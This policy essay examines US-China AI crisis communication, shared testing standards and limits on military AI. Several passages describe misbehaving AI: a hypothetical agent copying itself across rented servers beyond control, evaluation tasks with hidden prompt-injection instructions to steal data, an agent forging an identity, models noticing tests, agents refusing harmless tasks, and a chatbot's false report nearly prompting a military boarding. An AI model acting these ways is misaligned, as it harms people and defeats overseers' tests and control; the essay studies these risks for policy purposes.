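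Evidence on how much hotlines help comes from cases like these rather than from experiments. Ruhl notes that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. There seems to be no published war game that measures the effect, though one would be fairly easy to design. Teams of former officials could play the Chengdu crisis many times, with a working line for only half the teams, and researchers could count how often each group retaliated. The results would be better evidence of how former officials behave in games than of how Xi and Trump would act, but they could show which parts of a line matter most.

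### The September 2026 pledge

In October 2025 the American and Chinese defence chiefs agreed that their militaries needed channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions the memorandum after its numbered list of results, in the same sentence as the search for missing American servicemen's remains.

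Officials from the US and Chinese militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They considered additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon's account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither side published anything more specific. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later.

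The memorandum was still unfinished at the start of December, and this time the US seems to be causing the delay. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relays the South China Morning Post, cites unnamed sources who say that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what the memorandum should cover, while Beijing appears keen to finish it. If so, the older view that Washington is eager to talk while Beijing stays silent needs some revision.

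A Chinese analyst in the same article says the existing working groups are too junior and deal only with tactical incidents, such as close encounters between ships. They couldn't handle a crisis over Taiwan or one that involved nuclear weapons. The public accounts of the memorandum don't mention AI, and the AI incident channel from the same summit is a separate agreement. Unless the two governments connect the two, officials may have to work out which line to use if an AI agent breaks into a naval supply computer.

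### Shorter decision time

Twelve hours of silence was bad enough in 2001, when the damaged plane was already on a runway, but software can keep spreading during a silence. If the number of networks that agents have entered doubles every three hours, one network becomes 16 in 12 hours and more than 65,000 in the 48 hours' notice that the defence link needs.

Faster equipment would help only up to a point, because people still have to translate, check facts and think. The two governments could also gain time by agreeing to suspend automated counterattacks for two hours after either side sends a first message. Defences that only block traffic would keep running. The agreement would need limits, such as one pause per incident, because an attacker could otherwise keep sending messages to hold off retaliation.

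### Forged voices and messages

In mid-2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable obtained by American newspapers. The impostor used Signal, an ordinary messaging app. Doing the same on a dedicated line would also require the line's encryption keys. The Moscow-Washington link used keys on physical tapes, and each side had to reproduce and distribute the extra tapes for its own terminals, according to FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*.

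Keys can verify which terminal sent a message, but not whether the official using it speaks for the president or knows the truth. A second channel can help confirm that the official speaks for the president. For example, Beijing could ask the US ambassador to confirm an important promise in person.

A forgery can also do damage without reaching the hotline. Suppose a recording spreads on Chinese social media in which an American general seems to boast about the Chengdu attack. Watermarks, one of the measures Shoker and colleagues list, wouldn't expose it if the forger used software that doesn't add them. Washington could deny the recording over the hotline within minutes, but Chinese leaders would still face an angry public. This is a reason to agree on joint public statements as well.

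### Facts held by private companies

In 1967 President Johnson could find out from his own navy where its aircraft were going. In the Chengdu case the logs belong to a company, and the White House may have to reach the company's engineers before it can answer a simple question. Each major developer should therefore have an engineer on call who can read the logs and has permission to share them with the government. The developer may not know the answer either. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI didn't know for days that its agents were responsible. The official on the hotline must be free to say "we don't know yet", and it helps if both sides have practised receiving that answer.

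The company will probably be talking to the hospital too, and its lawyers may describe the event differently than the White House does. If the company calls it "unauthorised activity" while Washington calls it an accident, Beijing may suspect that one of them is lying. Engineers could exchange technical facts directly, while only the governments speak about intent and retaliation.

### An agent that neither side can stop

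The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents assumes that the owner of a weapon can try to make it harmless. But if an AI agent has copied itself to rented servers in a dozen countries, there may be nobody who can make it harmless. Even if the American company shuts down its own copy and Chinese officials disconnect the hospital, the other copies will keep attacking.

Washington and Beijing would then have to divide the work. One might ask hosting companies in Germany and Singapore to shut down servers while the other warns hospitals, and both would need the same list of addresses. They would also have to announce any countermeasures that look like attacks. If American cyber forces secretly broke into a server in Shenzhen to delete a copy of the agent, Chinese officials would find a second unexplained American intrusion in their logs.

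New copies could keep turning up for days, long after a call between presidents had ended, so the two technical teams would need to keep a line open throughout. They would need to bring in the leaders only for decisions that engineers can't make, such as whether to let the other country's specialists work on a server in their own country.

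## Interoperable standards for testing and describing AI systems

During the Chengdu crisis, American engineers might tell their Chinese counterparts that the agents in the hospital run on a model that "passed its cyber evaluation". Even over a good telephone line, the Chinese engineers would learn almost nothing from this unless they knew what the test was, how the company ran it and what score counts as a pass. Interoperable standards are meant to supply that information.

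### Words, measurements and procedures

Standards can cover definitions, measurements and procedures. Shared definitions settle, for example, what counts as a "serious incident". Even countries on good terms haven't agreed on this yet. Gomez and colleagues cite an OECD finding that laws and incident databases differ on whether near misses count and whether anyone has to be harmed. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the four functions of the US-China dialogue they propose.

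Shared measurement covers how to test for a dangerous capability. To learn whether a model can break into a hospital's computer network, testers might build a copy of the network, give the model hacking tools and count how often it gets in. Two governments that want comparable results have to agree on the network, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power the model can use.

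Shared procedures cover what developers do with test results. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so they can differ even though the procedure is shared. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

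A promise to stop when an AI system reaches a certain test score means little if the two states measure that score differently. They can't compare measurements until they agree on what they are measuring, so it makes sense to define shared terms first, though a government that wants to act quickly may prefer to announce a testing procedure.

### One form for different laws

Countries can use the same standard to describe an event and still decide what follows under their own laws. In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 items of information, such as what happened, how severe the harm was and what the AI system was doing, but only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

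An American and a Chinese official could both fill in this form for the Chengdu break-in. They would write that an AI agent entered a hospital's network without permission, that admissions stopped for a day and that nobody died. The officials would agree on these facts even if Californian and Chinese law differed on whether anyone had to report the break-in.

The OECD framework is voluntary, and China isn't an OECD member. But in 2019 China endorsed AI principles that the G20, a group of major economies, had drawn from the OECD's. Beijing may therefore accept OECD wording if it comes through a body that China belongs to.

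### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

It is harder to agree on a common way of measuring AI systems than on a common form for describing them, because a system's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved best scores of 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

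The set-ups differ in what the model can retain. With the Standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Testers can also adjust the model's reasoning effort, which also affects the score.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
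|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty restricted any model scoring above 80%, Astra would be over the limit in every row of the Provider Adapter column and under it in every row of the Standard column. Washington could say the model was exempt and Beijing could say it was not, both citing accurate scores. If the limit were 50%, the dispute would be about the effort setting, since the Standard score is above 50% at high effort and below it at medium.

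ARC Prize considers both set-ups legitimate. The Standard set-up compares models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI had reason to favour the Provider Adapter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its launch announcement for Astra, *GPT‑6 Astra*, cited the 99.9%.

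Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both figures on the day. Many less careful reports compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a custom adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard set-up. The Next Web did the same in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An official reading a one-page summary during a crisis could easily make the same mistake.

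Scores on hacking tests, which matter more for regulation than scores on puzzle games, also depend on the set-up, effort level and budget that testers choose. For a safety limit, the highest score testers can get is probably the better guide, because a determined attacker will also look for the best set-up. But the developer usually knows the best set-up, so each government would depend on the other's companies to reveal it. At the least, a shared standard should require every score to be reported with the set-up, effort level and budget that produced it.

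### Spacecraft, airliners and nuclear locks

American and Soviet engineers faced a physical version of this problem when they planned to join an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft in orbit. Earlier craft docked by pushing a probe on one into a cone on the other, so two craft with the same part couldn't connect. They agreed on a ring with three guide petals that could serve as either half of the connection. Each country then built its own ring. The surfaces that touched had to match, but the American ring absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulics and the Soviet one with an electromechanical system.

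The Apollo spacecraft used pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally used ordinary air at sea-level pressure. The Americans built an airlock to connect the two craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz so that crews could transfer more quickly. The craft docked on 17 July 1975, three years after the two governments signed the agreement. Neither side had to redesign its whole spacecraft or hand over its rocket technology.

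AI test results could have a similar interface, with an agreed format for reports and no exchange of models. The comparison is limited because engineers could adjust two metal rings until they fitted, and the rings then kept their shape, whereas a test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's.

International aviation shows how countries that distrust each other can maintain common standards for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets these standards under a 1944 convention. The Soviet Union joined only in 1970, and the People's Republic of China began to take part in 1974. A state that doesn't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs. Chinese controllers, for instance, assign altitudes in metres, while most of the world uses feet. American and other foreign crews convert the altitudes with a published table, so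 they can cross China safely even though the US and China never agreed on a unit.

That duty to declare differences would suit AI. If Chinese laboratories allow a model ten attempts at a hacking task and American ones allow three, each side can still interpret the other's results as long as both publish the number. ICAO can't fine a government that conceals a difference, but since 1999 it has audited how well states oversee safety.

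American openness about nuclear locks is a more delicate precedent. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorised use, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection, and that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan. By most accounts, the United States shared the idea and its purpose in the 1960s but not the circuits or the codes. The Soviet Union developed its own controls, and it is unclear how much the American disclosure influenced them. An AI laboratory could likewise tell a rival that it tests whether agents stay inside their isolated environment, and explain why, without disclosing the weaknesses it found.

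### Standards that both countries helped write

The main international body for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An American institute runs its secretariat, and it first met in Beijing in 2018. The United States and China are both voting members. The committee has published a common vocabulary and, in December 2023, ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. The organisation can hire an auditor to certify that it meets these requirements.

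Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which China has adopted as a national standard. But certification shows only that a company has a process for dealing with risks. Chinese officials can't learn from it whether the company's model can hack into a hospital's computers, because the standard contains no hacking test and no limit on capability.

A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework sorts risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in how people use it and wider effects on society. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, which also worry American laboratories, as well as threats to China's political and ideological security,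 which the US government would not accept as a shared category. The two governments could adopt the overlapping categories and leave out the rest.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that a model must not cross. American developers' own safety policies also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so the two sides already have comparable procedures, but their measurements are not comparable.

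### Joint tests without China

A network of government institutes comes closest to shared measurement. UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network.

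In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. They found no later ones. The United States did not take part in the test of agents.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this test in detail. One part, led by Singapore, gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools to carry them out. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. Still others tested whether the agent was careless, for example by asking it to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

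The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the previous exercise, which tested conversation rather than agents and had top pass rates of about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that a model that behaves safely in a chat may not do so once it has tools.

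An agent could fail without doing anything harmful, either by refusing a harmless task or, in the carelessness tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. A headline saying that the larger model "failed a safety test more than half the time" would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly conclude that it had done something harmful each time.

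The institutes also used two other AI models to mark the results. One model's marks differed from the human markers' in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The AI markers were usually too lenient. For example, they sometimes passed an agent that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the humans. If the US and China used the same AI marker, each in its own language, the same agent could be rated safer in the US than in China.

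The test was also too small to enforce a precise limit. If a model passes 46% of 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08

The model's true pass rate could be anywhere from 38% to 54%, so the test can't show whether it is above or below 50%. Reducing the margin of error from eight points to two would take about 2,400 tasks per language. This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample and leaves out disagreements between markers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise mainly as a study of testing methods.

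### Who runs the models

Some participants in a joint test have more control than others. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the test of agents, but there is no record that it ran a model in any exercise. Nor is there any record that Canada did, so wealth doesn't explain the difference. By contrast, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

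China is unlikely to accept the Kenyan or Canadian role in a test of its own models. Since February 2025 it has had its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together several Chinese institutions and presents itself as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. For now, the network tests models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese member, and Canada wrote the analysis of the Cantonese results.

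An American-Chinese test would probably have to let each side run the tasks on its own computers. They could start with an open model that both can download, so neither would have to hand over a secret one. Each would run the same few hundred harmless tasks and send the other its scores and logs. If the Americans got 60% and the Chinese 75%, engineers could look for the setting that caused the gap. Both sides would learn how well their measurements agree before relying on them for anything important.

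### Bessent's offer in November 2026

The two governments may be moving towards an exchange of this kind. Bessent said in his New York speech on 10 November that he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reports. This would be less than a common test, because each side could describe what its laboratories do without changing anything.

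The offer sounds slightly stronger in Chinese. Phoenix TV's report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), says that the United States hoped to exchange *guifan* on testing large models. The word can mean norms or specifications, which companies are supposed to follow, but a "best practice" is optional. The difference probably matters little in a news report, but it could cause a dispute in an agreement.

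It is also uncertain who would do the technical work. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and the two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November, as United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Trade officials can approve an exchange, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its Chinese counterparts would have to judge the quality of a hacking test.

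### Standards as a way to win markets

A company whose technology becomes the standard gains customers, and its rivals have to adapt. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with designated Chinese firms to access the secret encryption method. China shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and in 2006 ISO members rejected WAPI in favour of a rival standard that American companies supported. Each side could see the other as using security to protect its industry.

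Companies face similar temptations with AI tests. The choice between ARC-AGI-3 set-ups changed Astra's best score by 37 points, which gives a company reason to lobby for the set-up that raises its score. For a test of dangerous capabilities, companies would instead want the set-up that makes their models look weak. Requiring results from two set-ups would help, as would keeping safety thresholds separate from the rankings that companies use in advertising.

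### Tests that reveal dangerous knowledge

A realistic test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain some of the instructions for making one. Publishing the test would spread that information and let developers train their models on the questions, which would make later scores unreliable. A rival government that received the test in private could do the same. The joint test of agents avoided most of these problems by adapting public tasks and using simulated tools, but that is also one reason it provides little evidence about the most dangerous capabilities.

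Governments can share the test method without sharing the hazardous questions. They could agree on how to recruit novices, how much time to give them with and without the model, and how to score their plans. Each country would then write its own secret questions. The results would be less comparable, because one set of questions could be much easier than the other. Running both sets on a few older models would give a rough idea of the two sets' relative difficulty.

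### Models that notice a test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. Regulators exposed this in 2015, after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may also behave differently in a test, possibly without anyone intending it.

Seah and colleagues saw signs that models can notice a simulation. In English, the larger model appeared aware of it at least twice and the smaller one at least five times. These cases don't prove deception, and unrealistic tools explain many of them. In one case, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. This result is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the agent would have refused the same request outside a simulation.

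More realistic tools partly solve this problem. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, and Seah and colleagues recommend recording it. But the Provider Adapter, which produced Astra's highest score, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. Testers may therefore learn least about how a model reached its results in the set-up where it performs best. An agreement that relies on such tests should also require companies to monitor models after release and report behaviour that the tests missed.

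### Standards that take years

ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. AI models change much faster. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard set-up, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra within months. A committee that had begun designing a test around Sol's weaknesses would still have been working on the first draft when Astra came out. Slow standards can also delay laws. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies needed to comply.

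A small group of laboratories can write a test in weeks, but countries that had no say in it have less reason to trust the results. Governments could leave the parts that change slowly, such as vocabulary and the format of test reports, to ISO and let technical institutes replace the test tasks every few months. Each new set of tasks would first need a trial on some older models, so that engineers in both countries could tell whether a higher score came from a more capable model or an easier test.

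## Limits on high-risk uses, and how they can be checked

Limits on high-risk uses are promises to give up certain uses of AI, or to allow them only under stated conditions. A hacking test can show that a model can break into a hospital's network, but it doesn't stop an army from using the model for that. Limits are a bigger commitment for a state than warnings or shared tests, because a state that keeps them loses options it might want in a war.

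### The parts of a limit

Suppose that after the Chengdu break-in the two governments promise that neither army will let an AI agent shut down the other country's hospital computers unless an officer has approved the target. The promise would be less clear in practice than it sounds.

The promise binds only armies. A private company's agents broke into the hospital in Chengdu, so the same accident could happen again without violating the promise. Each government would have to pass a law to bind its own companies. The promise also covers only AI agents, although a conventional program that erases every disk it reaches could do the same damage. And it forbids only shutting computers down, so an army could still copy patient records or cut off the hospital's electricity.

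The promise includes no exceptions, so each side will probably invent some, such as one for a hospital whose servers also carry military traffic. It also does not specify what happens after a breach. The wronged side could complain in public, suspend its own promise, or go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

The condition about the officer is the hardest to write well. Human control of a decision means that the person making it has the authority, information and time to refuse. An officer who approves a list of 4,000 network addresses five minutes before the attack has the authority, but probably not the information and certainly not the time.

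### From Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on their first limit on military AI in Lima in November 2024. According to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), by China's state broadcaster (央视新闻), they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that the two countries should develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. The White House published nearly the same wording at the time. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it six months earlier, but only China did.

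The November 2026 understanding is broader and much less certain. Bessent described it to CNBC the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and AsiaOne quotes three versions from the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone's choice of route, while the third might cover only the start of a war.

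The Chinese account doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions no military limit. Global Times (2026), relaying the official news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi had already used that last phrase at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

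No written statement from the talks contains the understanding, VOA noted, but the leaders did put other matters in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted a four-point declaration on matters including strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The report also cites an NBC interview in which Trump said he and Xi had agreed that minimal AI safeguards would be a good thing but hadn't gone into definitions.

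| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act covered | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major military actions" or "any military decisions" |
| System covered | Any machine that might take that decision | "SI", undefined |
| What people must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" |
| Exceptions | None stated | Perhaps anything that isn't "major" |
| After a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
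| Public record | Matching statements from both governments | Bessent's interview, and a Chinese readout without the military limit |

"Involved" is weaker than "control", because a sergeant who switches on a computer is involved in whatever it does next, even if he can't control it. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. As Treasury secretary, Bessent also has no authority over American forces. An order from the Pentagon, or a matching sentence from China's defence ministry, would be better evidence that the understanding changes what soldiers do.

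The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If a Chinese early-warning program wrongly reported an American attack and Xi ordered a launch in response, the launch would still satisfy that wording because a human made the decision. American nuclear policy in 2022 was broader, requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The two governments could add "informing" to the Lima wording without giving up any weapon.

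### Missile defence and cyber defence

A low-flying anti-ship missile may come over a warship's horizon at a distance of about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 1,000 metres a second in 25. Many warships therefore have an automatic mode in which the defences fire without an order. Bessent's first version would forbid this, and no navy would agree to that. His other two versions would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation.

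A small defensive action can have large consequences. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British and an American aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles, killing three airmen. If the pilots had been Chinese and the battery in Taiwan, two brief defensive engagements could have started a war. A better limit would allow automatic fire only at uncrewed objects, inside an announced area, while an officer who can switch the system off is watching. Even that would work only if the system could tell an aircraft from a missile.

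The Shenzhen wording is harder to apply to cyber defence. For example, an American officer could switch on a defensive agent in March. In June, the agent could detect an intrusion from servers in Shenzhen and disable 300 of them within a minute, including one that a clinic uses for appointments. The officer could say that a human launched the operation. No single shutdown would look major, and nobody in Washington would have known about any of them until afterwards.

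Here the limit should depend on whose computer the agent changes. An agent could freely block traffic and disconnect machines on its own side's networks, but a person would have to approve every action that alters a machine in the other country. This would slow the defence, sometimes with serious consequences, but it would also stop two such agents from attacking each other's networks while both officers slept.

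### What Stanislav Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites' sensors had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov didn't have the power to launch anything, but his report could have set off preparations for a launch. Relations were very bad, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. He later said he made his decision because a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain.

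The evidence doesn't establish that Petrov alone saved the world, because much of the story comes from him and his superiors would have had a chance to notice that the radars had detected nothing. The case still shows what he contributed. He had knowledge that the program lacked, including what an American attack would look like, and a second source of evidence that didn't depend on the satellites. He also had several minutes and could reject the warning without first proving the computer wrong. An officer who sees only the computer's conclusion, with ten seconds left on a countdown, has almost none of these advantages.

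### When people follow the machine

People often follow a computer's advice even when they have better evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them the instruments were reliable.

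More recently, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Neither study tested officers in combat, but the second suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer worse at checking it than no course at all.

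In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system called Lavender marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. Its unnamed sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army disputed this account and said that analysts examined each target independently.

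Reviews that catch very different numbers of errors can all satisfy a rule that a human must be "involved", and we can roughly estimate the differences. If a system marks 1,000 people as targets and 10% are wrong, 100 people are on the list by mistake. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 of them on the list. One who accepts bad advice as often as the students in Skitka's study leaves 65. One who checks only that the target is male leaves nearly all the wrongly marked men.

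A stricter rule could require the reviewer to see the evidence before the recommendation, to have a minimum time for each target, and to record a reason. Commanders could also insert known mistakes among the recommendations to measure how many the reviewers catch, as airport security staff do with fake images of weapons. These checks suit an air force that plans its strikes hours in advance, but not a ship with 25 seconds left to respond.

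### The Chinese ship

A person can also make a bad decision well before a weapon is involved. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to a CNN investigation, reported in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

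According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report, so the officers who received it had little reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

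CNN's sources are unnamed, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions. One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess, since Beijing might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. But the operation would have complied with every version of the Shenzhen understanding, because humans requested the intelligence, circulated it, planned the boarding and ordered the aircraft to take off.

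Humans also stopped the operation, because someone had the time and a reason to check the source. It is unclear how much of this was luck. Experts cited by Hindustan Times say different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common way to verify their output. Another source told CNN there was "no real guidance" for how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. The Shenzhen understanding would be more useful if it also required each country to label AI-written intelligence and confirm it from a separate source before moving forces against the other's ships or aircraft.

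### Declarations that fewer states sign

Other governments have tried to get more countries to agree to more detailed limits on military AI. Agreement among the major powers on these limits has declined since 2023.

| Effort | Who joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 states by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
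| Second REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states | Yes | No |
| Third REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The Hague summit produced a general call for responsible use, which China could sign because it required very little. The Seoul document was more specific and included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. China declined to sign it, then accepted similar nuclear language in Lima two months later. That suggests China objected to something other than the nuclear promise, perhaps to signing a text that American allies had written.

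The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* isn't legally binding. States that endorse it say they will test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft, from February 2023, also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The final version gained more support but dropped this provision, which was the clearest limit in the draft.

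### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks have the widest membership and could produce a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

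The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Negotiators reached a compromise on 21 November after arguing for hours over a few words. It gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The decision creates no new restrictions, although the existing laws of war still apply, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

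The United States was therefore opposing binding rules in Geneva in the same week that Bessent announced the understanding from Shenzhen. The two positions are compatible if Washington will make promises about human involvement but won't let a treaty define them. China also keeps its options open. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons with several extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon.

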